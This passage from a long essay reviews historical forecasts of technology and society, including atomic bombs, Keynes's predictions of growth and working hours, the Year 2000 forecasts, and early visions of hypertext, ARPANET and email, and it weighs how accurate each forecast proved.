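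Some of his dates were close. The first nuclear plant to supply a public grid opened near Moscow in 1954, a year after his fictional engines. His bombs were much less accurate. He assumed that someone would learn to speed up radioactive decay, so his bombs erupt like small volcanoes for weeks or years, losing half their power every seventeen days. He also assumed that almost anyone could make them, and in the novel adventurers and "political desperadoes" make their own. But only states have built the plants needed to produce the explosive material. This second mistake affected his politics, because a weapon that any gang can make is a much stronger argument for world government than one that only a few states can afford.

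### Szilard's chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932 and fled to London the next year. That September he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard later recalled that he was crossing a London street when he saw how such power might be possible. If a neutron, a particle with no electric charge, split an atom and the atom released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After eighty doublings, this chain reaction would have split about as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

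Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied mostly on reactions that don't work, and on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had observed. A physicist could reasonably have ignored the patent, but Szilard knew from Wells what a working version would mean, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, more than four years after he applied for the patent, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium.

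Szilard described a discovery by what it would do and worked out some of its consequences before anyone had made it. A physician could have predicted a cure for plague in the same way, without any idea of what an antibiotic was.

Others still thought a chain reaction unlikely in 1939. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells how the physicist Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" when a colleague asked him about the idea. Fermi then explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of a weapon that could destroy a city is worth preparing for, so someone could accept Fermi's estimate and still act as Szilard did.

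Szilard's own idea of the weapon was still vague. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. According to the encyclopedia article *Einstein–Szilard letter*, scientists then thought a chain reaction would need several tons of material.

### A bomb without a defence

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, drastically reduced that estimate in March 1940. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which captures many neutrons without splitting. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), the two calculated that if someone separated out the other 0.7 percent, uranium-235, about a pound of it would be enough for a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite.

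Frisch and Peierls said they were not competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but they discussed it very well. They expected that no structure could withstand the explosion and that no shelter could protect people on a large scale. The wind would carry radioactive material for miles and kill civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. Because scientists had already published the relevant theory, Germany might be building one. Frisch and Peierls concluded that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start work at once even if it never intended to attack anyone. They had described the central idea of nuclear deterrence five years before anyone had a bomb.

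Their figures were badly wrong. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, roughly 140 times their estimate, and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. They thought a separation plant might be small enough to escape notice, but the American plants in Tennessee were enormous. Their strategic conclusions still held because atomic explosives are so much more powerful than ordinary ones. The complete bomb weighed more than four tonnes, but one aircraft could carry it, and it was over three thousand times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

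### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists working on the bomb at the University of Chicago completed a secret report for the US government. James Franck chaired the committee, which included Szilard. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) considered several ways the United States might stay safe and rejected them all.

Secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists in Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union already understood the basic physics. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had some of its own. American industry could build more and bigger bombs than any rival. But a rival with fewer bombs could still destroy American cities in a surprise attack, and it might strike first because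 it feared being outgunned.

The Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project, had expected it to take up to twenty years. The report's estimate was right partly because spies had passed American designs to Moscow, a reason the report had not given. However, its argument required only that Soviet scientists could do the work themselves within a few years.

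The committee predicted the politics of atomic weapons better than it predicted how quickly their power would grow. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the first test reached that size five weeks after the prediction. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 500 times as powerful.

Franck and colleagues proposed international control either by rationing uranium ore, which would also have prevented nuclear power, or by allowing production and accounting for every pound mined. They insisted that inspectors would have to enforce any agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, now checks states' accounts of their nuclear material in much this way. But its inspections mostly bind states without nuclear weapons, and they did not prevent the arms race. Sixty years after the report, Vaynman (2005) wrote that the same questions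 about controlling material and restraining an arms race "linger unresolved".

The committee thought that if control failed, the only other protection was to break up the big cities. It calculated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. The country would therefore have to scatter its people and factories so widely that no 500 square miles were worth attacking. No American government attempted this. The committee had rejected deterrence because it thought a surprise attack would cripple the country and that retaliating with bombers would be difficult. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles, which first went on patrol in 1960, made it very hard to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once. Rejecting deterrence was the committee's main mistake about institutions, and it proved wrong partly because of this later invention.

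### What one property could tell them

All these forecasts relied on a single property of the bomb, its destructive power per unit of weight. Suppose 100 bombers attack and the defenders shoot down 90. The other ten would damage some streets and factories if they carried ordinary bombs, but could destroy ten cities if they carried atomic ones. A defence that would have been excellent in 1940 is therefore almost useless, and a state's safety depends on what its rivals decide to do. Each state then has a strong reason to build its own bomb, or to seek an agreement it can verify.

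The forecasters also had to consider only a few governments, whose fear of attack and distrust of rivals were familiar from centuries of diplomacy. Someone forecasting the telephone, by contrast, had to guess what millions of households would enjoy. Few technologies have one property that matters so much, and it is unclear whether AI does.

But they could not tell from this property how governments would respond. They started from similar premises and all identified the problem the bomb would create for governments, but they disagreed about the solution. Wells predicted world government, Frisch and Peierls recommended a counter-threat, and the Franck committee proposed inspections or scattered cities.

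These successes were not independent either. Wells relied on Soddy, and Szilard had read Wells before he joined Franck's committee. Frisch and Peierls helped bring about what they predicted. Their memorandum led to a British committee whose 1941 report influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. These documents are also famous partly because they were right. A fair estimate of how often people foresaw the bomb's effects would require searching for forgotten forecasts, as Pool's group did for the telephone.

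### Moonshine and free electricity

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power was more reasonable than it now sounds. In his talk, he was discussing experiments at Cambridge in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Atomic nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, so most protons miss, and the beam uses far more energy than the experimenters get back. Rutherford was right about that method, but according to one record of the talk, he added, wrongly, that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. He did not doubt that the energy existed, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

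According to The New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge supports Szilard. If Popper is right, we should be equally wary of experts who rule out future discoveries and experts who promise them.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the opposite mistake in 1954 when he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, on which the commission had a secret programme. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When reporters asked Strauss a few days after the speech about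 commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1955 he called fusion a very long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but was giving his own opinion.

People in the electricity business didn't believe Strauss. The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel still leaves $80 to pay for power stations, wires and staff. Factory owners who installed electric motors could likewise save little on power, because it was such a small part of their costs. The enormous energy in uranium transformed war, but it could not make electricity nearly free. Still, the Atlantic Council (2018) judged that much of Strauss's speech had come true, including its predictions of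 faster travel, longer lives and the end of great famines.

### Twenty-five nuclear powers

In 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful". He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested one device. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed countries at the start of 2026, with about 12,187 weapons between them.

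Kennedy was answering a question about talks to ban nuclear tests and warned of what might happen if they failed, so it would be unfair to count his forecast simply as wrong. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most other states agreed not to acquire the bomb, came into force in 1970. If his warning helped to bring about these agreements, it helped to prevent what he feared. But he was also arguing for a treaty and had reason to stress the danger. His figures may have been too high even if no treaty had been signed, since many states that could have built a bomb could rely on a nuclear-armed ally or did not want the expense.

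### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Few people confidently expected this. Wells thought only a catastrophic atomic war would bring peace. The Franck committee wrote that an arms race was "likely to lead" to war, although it also noted that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and had not used them. Frisch and Peierls came closer with their idea of a counter-threat, which works only if it discourages an attack, but they did not predict how long it would work. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars. But as late as 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow thought some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years if the arms race continued.

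Snow was wrong, but the long peace does not show that the more cautious warnings were wrong too, because a war can be likely and still not happen. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to causing one.

| Level | What forecasters got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Wells expected atomic bombs; Szilard conceived the chain reaction | Rutherford doubted useful power; Frisch and Peierls put the uranium needed at about a pound |
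| Use | Frisch and Peierls expected bombs to serve as a threat | Wells expected atomic cars and aircraft; few expected 81 years without use in war |
| System | The Franck committee expected states to keep accounts of uranium | Frisch and Peierls expected inconspicuous plants; Strauss expected almost free electricity |
| Organisation | The Franck committee saw that cities would be vulnerable | Wells expected mass unemployment from atomic power; nobody broke up the cities |
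| Institution | Arms race, deterrence, attempts at international control | World government; Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear powers |

Forecasters predicted institutions about as well as they predicted the device, and considerably better than they predicted civilian uses. The bomb was easier to forecast than printing, the telephone or factory electricity because its main political effects did not depend on what customers wanted or what other inventors would build around it. Nuclear power did depend on customers and other inventors, and forecasts of it were much worse, even though it used the same physics and the forecasts often came from the same people.

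## Forecasts of a whole society: 1930 and 1967

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes described what life might be like in a hundred years, and in 1967 two overlapping groups of Americans described the year 2000. They wanted to know how rich people would be, how people would spend their time, and what would become of families, universities and governments, whereas the forecasters of the telephone and the atomic bomb were working out the effects of a single invention. The year 2000 has passed and Keynes's century has about four years left, so we can judge most of what they wrote.

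### Keynes and compound growth

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, as the Great Depression was beginning. British income per person had fallen slightly since the start of the First World War, according to two of the sixteen economists who reassess the essay in *Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga. Keynes nevertheless predicted that within a century the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high.

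This needs less growth than it seems to. If income grows by the same percentage every year, each year's growth adds to a larger base:

| Growth per year | Income after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.7 |
| 1.4% | 4.0 |
| 2.1% | 8.0 |
| 2.9% | 17.4 |

Keynes's forecast therefore required growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He suggested that the stock of buildings and machines might grow by 2 percent a year and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent, but he did not explain how he combined the two. Economists now often assume that 1 percent more capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of a percent. On that assumption, and with a constant population, Keynes's rates give growth of nearly 1.7 percent a year, which would make people about five times richer in a century.

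He could also have used a much faster growth rate. American factory output per head had risen by 40 percent between 1919 and 1925, during the surge that followed electrification. If he had extended that rate for a century, he would have predicted a rise of about 270 times. He mentioned the 40 percent figure but did not base his forecast on it or on the slump.

The forecast has held up well. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) reports that British income per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, even though Britain grew more slowly than most other rich countries. In Pecchi and Piga's volume, Fabrizio Zilibotti found average growth of 2.9 percent a year across many countries over half a century. At that rate, incomes would rise seventeenfold in a century, though growth may not continue at that pace.

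Keynes's forecast of total output was right even though his conditions failed. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but the Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Total output was easier to forecast than its contents because Keynes only had to assume that people would keep inventing things at a fairly steady pace, not name the inventions. Karl Popper's argument that we cannot predict new knowledge does not rule out that assumption, although the steady pace could always end.

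Keynes said little about who would receive the income. Robert Solow, in the same volume, calls this a serious flaw. If machines can easily replace workers, owners of machines will receive a growing share of income, and in the extreme case people's only income would come from what they owned. Keynes did warn of "technological unemployment", which occurs when employers find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary.

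### What happened to the fifteen-hour week

Keynes is better known for a forecast that failed. He thought that people in 2030 would have met their basic needs and would struggle to fill their time. They would still want a little work to feel contented, so they would share out what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". The inventor Buckminster Fuller and the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz made similar forecasts, as The Roots of Progress notes in *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*

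Keynes's forecast of working hours was not absurd in 1930. Annual hours per worker had fallen by almost 30 percent in Europe and the United States since 1870, or from 100 to about 70 on an index. If the index kept falling by five points a decade, it would reach 20 in 2030. Starting from the hours a British man worked in Keynes's time, that is about 14 hours a week. If it fell by the same percentage each decade instead, it would reach 39, or about 27 hours a week. Both projections fit the past equally well, but the second implies almost twice as much work as the first.

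Working hours fell much less than either line implies. According to Crafts, British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year.

The result looks different when Crafts measures paid work over a whole life. He takes the years that a 20-year-old man could expect to live, subtracts his expected years of retirement, and multiplies the rest by average annual working hours. For 1931 this gives (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,500, or about 106,000 hours of paid work. For 2011 it gives (59.4 − 16.37) × 1,840, or about 79,000. After allowing eight hours a day for sleep, he finds that the man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more time free from paid work than the man in 1931.

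Keynes did not forecast how much time people would have outside paid work over a lifetime, so Crafts constructed a forecast for him. It assumes a fifteen-hour week and retirement at 65. It also uses the death rates of 1961, because demographers in the 1930s expected no further rise in life expectancy for people over 70. The result is an increase of 53 percent, slightly less than men actually gained.

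That calculation supports only part of the forecast. Nearly 70 percent of the extra time comes in retirement, while Keynes was describing how people of all ages would live. Men also spend more of their time away from paid work on housework and child care than they used to, so Crafts estimates that leisure alone rose by about 42 percent, compared with the 56.5 percent implied by his version of Keynes's forecast. He had to guess how much housework men did in 1931, and he counts only men. The share of married British women with paid jobs rose from about 10 percent in 1931 to 49 percent in 1971, a possibility Keynes did not mention.

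Longer retirements also help explain why people still work long hours. A 65-year-old man could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so the man in 2011 needed about 1.6 times the savings for the same standard of living.

Gary Becker and Luis Rayo offer another explanation in Pecchi and Piga's volume. They think Keynes was misled by the example of English gentlemen who lived on inherited property. Suppose a worker's wage doubles from £10 to £20 an hour. He can afford more free time, but each free hour now costs him £20 in lost pay. A landlord whose rents double can also afford more free time, and taking it costs him no more than before. Becker and Rayo point to citizens of the Gulf states with oil income, who reportedly work three or four hours a day, close to Keynes's figure. Most people in rich countries, however, became rich through their wages.

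Robert Frank and Benjamin Friedman emphasise new products. Someone content with the goods of 1930 might well get by on a short working week, but people now also want air conditioning, computers and modern medicine. Keynes could not have listed these, so this part of his mistake fits the idea that forecasters miss effects that depend on later inventions.

New products cannot be the whole explanation, because the French and Germans can buy them as well. Richard Freeman reports that employed Americans worked about 30 percent more hours a year than employed people in France and Germany. Joseph Stiglitz suggests that advertising and habit shape what people want, which could lead one society towards leisure and another towards consumption. Differences in taxes, unions and holiday laws probably matter too.

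Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. This could explain why people with stagnant wages did not cut their hours, but the well-off did not cut theirs either. Crafts finds that highly educated British men did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, while the least educated did less. Freeman's version of the inequality argument, that a larger gap between success and failure gives everyone more reason to work long hours, fits this better.

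Keynes also expected morals to change, with people coming to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". But he added that the world would have to keep rewarding greed for at least another hundred years, so nobody can yet call this forecast wrong.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that studied the future. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century.

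*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to grade the list. Each judge scored every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

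The accuracy of the forecasts varied widely between fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than about half were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included health, transport, defence and materials. He thinks this is because computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

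One of the best-rated forecasts was that satellites would broadcast directly to receivers in people's homes. Satellites already carried television across the Atlantic in 1967, but the ground stations needed dishes as much as 26 metres across. For home reception, engineers still had to build more powerful satellites and cheaper electronics. By 1994 an American family could buy a dish 18 inches wide. People already watched television in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener did not have to guess whether anyone would want the service.

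Another forecast was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Researchers had proposed the year before that very pure glass fibres could carry light signals over long distances, but nobody made a good enough fibre until 1970. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. The forecast's success depended on an invention that had not yet been made, but researchers had already described it, and "perhaps" allowed for other technologies.

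Their forecast that people would use nuclear explosives for digging and mining was among the worst rated. In 1962 an American test in Nevada dug a crater about 390 metres wide, but it also spread radioactive dust over several states. The United States abandoned the idea in 1977, and the Soviet Union stopped in 1988 after more than a hundred such explosions. Kahn knew as much about nuclear explosives as almost any civilian and was right about what they could do, but he misjudged what the public, governments and customers would accept.

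The forecast of human hibernation lasting months or years failed at a much earlier stage, because the technology itself never arrived. Some animals hibernate, so the idea broke no law of nature, but nobody had put a person into that state even for a day. There was no record of improvement to extrapolate from, so the forecast was based on hope.

How badly 45 percent reflects on Kahn and Wiener depends on how confident they were. They wrote that someone responsible could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to happen, or only that they thought most of them likely. To judge their confidence, Muehlhauser used a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of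 five to one in favour imply a probability of 83 percent. If everything on the main list was likelier than that, they should have got more than 83 right. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

Kahn and Wiener were more careful about society as a whole. They wrote "surprise-free projections", which continued existing trends, and warned that the absence of surprises would itself be very surprising. If a projection has ten independent features, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 percent. That projection may still be more likely than any other single one.

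### The Commission on the Year 2000

Kahn also belonged to the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in 1965. The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired the commission, and much of Kahn's book began as background material for it. The commission's first papers appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus* with chapters on privacy, family life, religion, universities and world politics.

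Bell was tired of predictions about gadgets. He made fun of one that fashionable women would have live butterflies fluttering around their hair, and of Marshall McLuhan's claim that the wheel would be obsolete. He thought the gadgets of America in 2000 would be more like those of 1967 than different, and that the country's social arrangements mattered more. He also said that no reliable method of forecasting existed, so the commission would describe alternatives instead of making predictions, though his own essay contains plenty of predictions.

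His best forecasts concerned work and education. He said that the economy was moving from goods to services and that universities would become "gatekeepers" to good positions. Manufacturing's share of American jobs then fell from about 27 percent in 1967 to 13 percent in 2000, and the share of adults with a degree rose from 10 to 26 percent. Both trends were already under way, but predicting that they would continue was not trivial, since many trends stop.

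He was less accurate in saying that innovation was moving from industrial corporations to universities and research organisations. Business's share of American research and development funding instead rose from about a third in 1967 to about 70 percent in 2000. He expected a national computer system that would let people order goods from home, but he also thought that people might soon be able to control ageing and that weather modification was coming. By 2000, American life expectancy had risen by about six years, but no one could control ageing.

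Other contributors wrote about the institutions that forecasters supposedly miss. The legal scholar Harry Kalven feared that technology might leave Americans with no more privacy than soldiers in a barracks, and imagined someone getting rich by renting out private rooms. He was right to expect less privacy, but Americans in 2000 could still easily find a room to be alone in, and had lost privacy mainly through the records that companies and governments kept about them.

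The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought that concern about population would lead either to very small families and greater acceptance of childless marriages, or to a society in which a minority of families specialised in raising children. The first is a fair description of what followed. By 2000, nearly a fifth of American women in their early forties had no children, about twice the share in the mid-1970s. The second did not happen. Mead deserves credit for the first possibility, but less than if she had offered it alone.

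The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected the American system of alliances and influence to be falling apart by 2000. Instead, the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no serious military rival. He named China among the countries that would fill the gap left by American decline, which looks more perceptive now than it did in 2000. Bell had said that America's relations with the rest of the world were the hardest kind of change to forecast, and Huntington's chapter supports that view.

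Bell also quoted Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who told a women's political club that housewives in 2000 would probably have a box-shaped robot maid with several arms. Seaborg imagined a new machine but left the household around it unchanged. About 41 percent of American women had or were looking for paid work in 1967, compared with 60 percent in 2000. Keynes had overlooked the same change in Britain. The American change had been under way for decades by 1967 and did not depend on an unforeseen invention, so the need for further inventions does not explain why Seaborg missed it.

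The commission's writers did about as well on institutions as Kahn and Wiener did on technology. This judgement is rough because it is based on only a few chapters, and nobody has graded the whole volume as Albright graded the list.

### What larger studies found

Larger studies support some of these impressions. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

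The electrical engineers of 1900 fit this pattern, since they were right that factories would adopt individual motors but expected this sooner than it happened. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too early, which suggests that most don't share the long-sightedness Paul David saw in these engineers.

They also found, like Albright, that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. The same was true of forecasts about robots, but they could not tell why from their data. Overall hit rates vary widely between studies of this kind. In a 2019 survey, Muehlhauser identified two others with rates of 76 and 37 percent, but neither number means much unless we know how hard the forecasts were.

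### Why two readers of the record disagree

Holden Karnofsky and the programmer Dan Luu reached nearly opposite conclusions about futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky argues that people who think reasonably hard about the distant future are often right. Luu scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that those he could grade were right 3 to 10 percent of the time.

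Karnofsky wanted forecasters who were not famous for being right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and asked a firm called Arb Research to score their non-fiction. Arb sorted each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky left the third group out of his percentages. Luu would drop the ambiguous ones but count near misses as wrong. Arb did not separate the two, so the harshest version of Luu's rule counts the whole group as wrong:

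| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Group left out | Group counted as wrong | Group given half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 45% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 34% |

This rule lowers the scores by three to nine points, far too little to explain the disagreement. It can matter more when near misses are common. The futurist Andy Hines regraded Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Kahn and Wiener's score could therefore be 49 or 74 percent, depending on whether near misses count.

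Deciding what counts as a prediction has a larger effect. Arb gave full marks to a passage that said people "may well" use computers to encourage creativity. Luu would not score it, because it could not have been wrong. Suppose a writer makes eight firm predictions, two of which come true, and twelve "may well" statements, nine of which come true. The writer scores 25 percent if only the firm predictions count and 55 percent if all the statements do.

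Luu's rule is better for measuring accuracy, since otherwise a forecaster can improve a score by hedging. But it also discards the information a forecaster gives by honestly saying "may well" when the evidence is mixed. A probability would express that uncertainty in a form that can be graded, but almost none of these writers gave one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Luu and Karnofsky assessed. A supporter claimed that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions had come true or nearly so. Luu checked the list the supporter cited and put the figure at 7 percent. Karnofsky relied on two assessments by volunteers, who rated the predictions about 2009 true about as often as false, but rated those about 2019 false almost three times as often as true. He called the record "mediocre" to "fine".

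Luu rightly objects that the volunteers chose which questions to answer, so adding up all their votes does not show what share of the predictions was true. He instead averaged the grades for each prediction, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and rounded to the nearest grade, which left only 3 of 105 predictions as "true". But this method is harsh, because if four volunteers grade a prediction 1 and a fifth grades it 4, the average of 1.6 rounds to 2 and the prediction no longer counts as true.

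Kurzweil's record also complicates Albright's explanation for the success of computer forecasts. Kurzweil relied on the same improving trend, but he wrongly predicted that by 2010 separate computers would disappear into people's glasses and clothes. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", one of their best-rated, was much broader. A steady trend helps a forecaster predict how powerful computers will be, but it helps much less in predicting what people will do with them. A broad forecast is also easier to get right than a specific one.

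Luu thinks good forecasters succeed because they know their subject deeply and study their mistakes. His example is Microsoft executives in the 1990s, whose memos he admires. Pool's group reached a similar conclusion about the telephone. But Luu admits that he chose his successful forecasters from memory, and he judged the memos on their general vision because they gave no clear dates. He held the futurists to a stricter standard, so his comparison exaggerates the difference.

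Even a perfect scoring rule would not measure how difficult the predictions were. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who made wild claims. That record shows good judgement, but it would not help anyone picture a transformed world. Arb tried to account for difficulty by rating how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. On the difficult ones, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21 and Heinlein once out of 17. But the graders already knew what had happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Muehlhauser suggests a better baseline, a survey from the same period in which experts gave a probability for each innovation, but he found no such survey for Kahn and Wiener's list.

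## The internet as its builders and critics foresaw it, 1945 to 2000

Kahn and Wiener forecast computers and communication better than anything else, so the internet should have been one of the easier technologies to foresee. Many of the people who forecast it were also building it or already using it, which gave them a great advantage over the merchant of 1500.

### Bush's desk

Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the Second World War, wanted to help researchers cope with more publications than they could read. In *As We May Think* (1945), he proposed the "memex", a desk that would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. He expected photographers to shrink pages to a hundredth of their height and width, so that a library of a million volumes would fit into one end of the desk.

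The main novelty in Bush's design was a way to link documents. Someone studying why Turkish bows outperformed English ones in the Crusades could link an encyclopedia article to a page of history, and then to a textbook on elasticity. Later, he could press a button to move from each item to the next. He could keep this "trail" for years and give a friend a photographic copy. Bush expected publishers to sell encyclopedias with trails already in them. He also expected a new profession of "trail blazers" who would find paths through published work.

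Anyone who has followed links on the web will recognise Bush's description of how people would use the memex, although he had the wrong device. The memex was a desk that stored documents on film, whereas we store them digitally. The desks were not connected to each other, so their owners would have had to buy most of the contents on film. Bush mostly kept to known technologies because he thought that "prophecy based on extension of the known has substance", and in 1945 film was a far better way to store a page than any computer. His description of the memex's use did not depend on film. He also expected trail blazing to become a profession, but it never became much of one, since volunteers link the articles in Wikipedia and search engines rank pages automatically.

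Bush also influenced the technology he predicted. The engineer Douglas Engelbart read the article in 1945 and later built a system of linked documents at the Stanford Research Institute.

### Licklider and Taylor's network

Around 1968, Engelbart held a project meeting through his computer. Everyone sat in one room and could call up each other's files on shared screens, and in two days they did what might normally have taken a week. Two of those present were J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at MIT, and Robert Taylor, who ran the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In their paper *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), they predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face.

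At the time, about a thousand people belonged to half a dozen groups that each shared a large computer, and ARPA was planning to connect 14 such machines. Licklider and Taylor expected these groups to merge into communities "not of common location, but of common interest". Members would seldom telephone or travel on business, and each would have a program called an OLIVER to take notes, keep track of its owner's friends and handle minor matters.

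They also asked who could afford this. They put the cost of an hour online at about $16, including $5 for a share of the processor and $3 for the line. A day trip from Boston to Washington cost $64 in fares and four hours of travel time worth another $64, so eight hours of meetings there also came to $16 an hour. But the price of processing was halving every two years, so the $5 would fall to about 63 cents in six years. The price of the line was falling much more slowly and would become the largest cost. Pool's group found that the best forecasts of the telephone also combined technical and market analysis.

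Licklider and Taylor thought much less carefully about society. They expected people to be happier online because they would choose their companions by shared interests, but did not consider what swindlers or zealots might do with the same freedom. They did warn that the network could widen inequality if only some people had access. They also wrote, perhaps jokingly, that unemployment would disappear because everyone would be busy debugging software.

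### A network for sharing computers fills with mail

ARPA built its network, the ARPANET, mainly so that researchers could use each other's computers. E-mail was less of a surprise than people often say. The Computer History Museum's *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) dates the first e-mail program to 1965 and lists e-mail as one reason for the ARPANET in October 1967. Licklider and Taylor knew that computers could pass messages but thought it more important that people could work on the same documents and models.

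The ARPANET made its first connection in October 1969. Within three years Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at one of ARPA's contractors, had written a program that sent mail between computers and used the @ sign in addresses. According to Hafner and Lyon (2009) in *Email History*, a 1973 ARPA study found that e-mail made up three-quarters of the network's traffic.

Writers have repeated for decades that email made up 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973, but the source of this figure is hard to find. The historian Thomas Haigh asked his colleagues about it in *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?* (2020). One of them traced it to a 2011 article by Stephen Lukasik, a former director of ARPA, who attributed it to a 1974 study by the research organisation MITRE. Lukasik told Gizmodo in an interview, *In the 1970s, Email Was Special*, that he had commissioned the study. Nobody in Haigh's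 discussion could find a copy.

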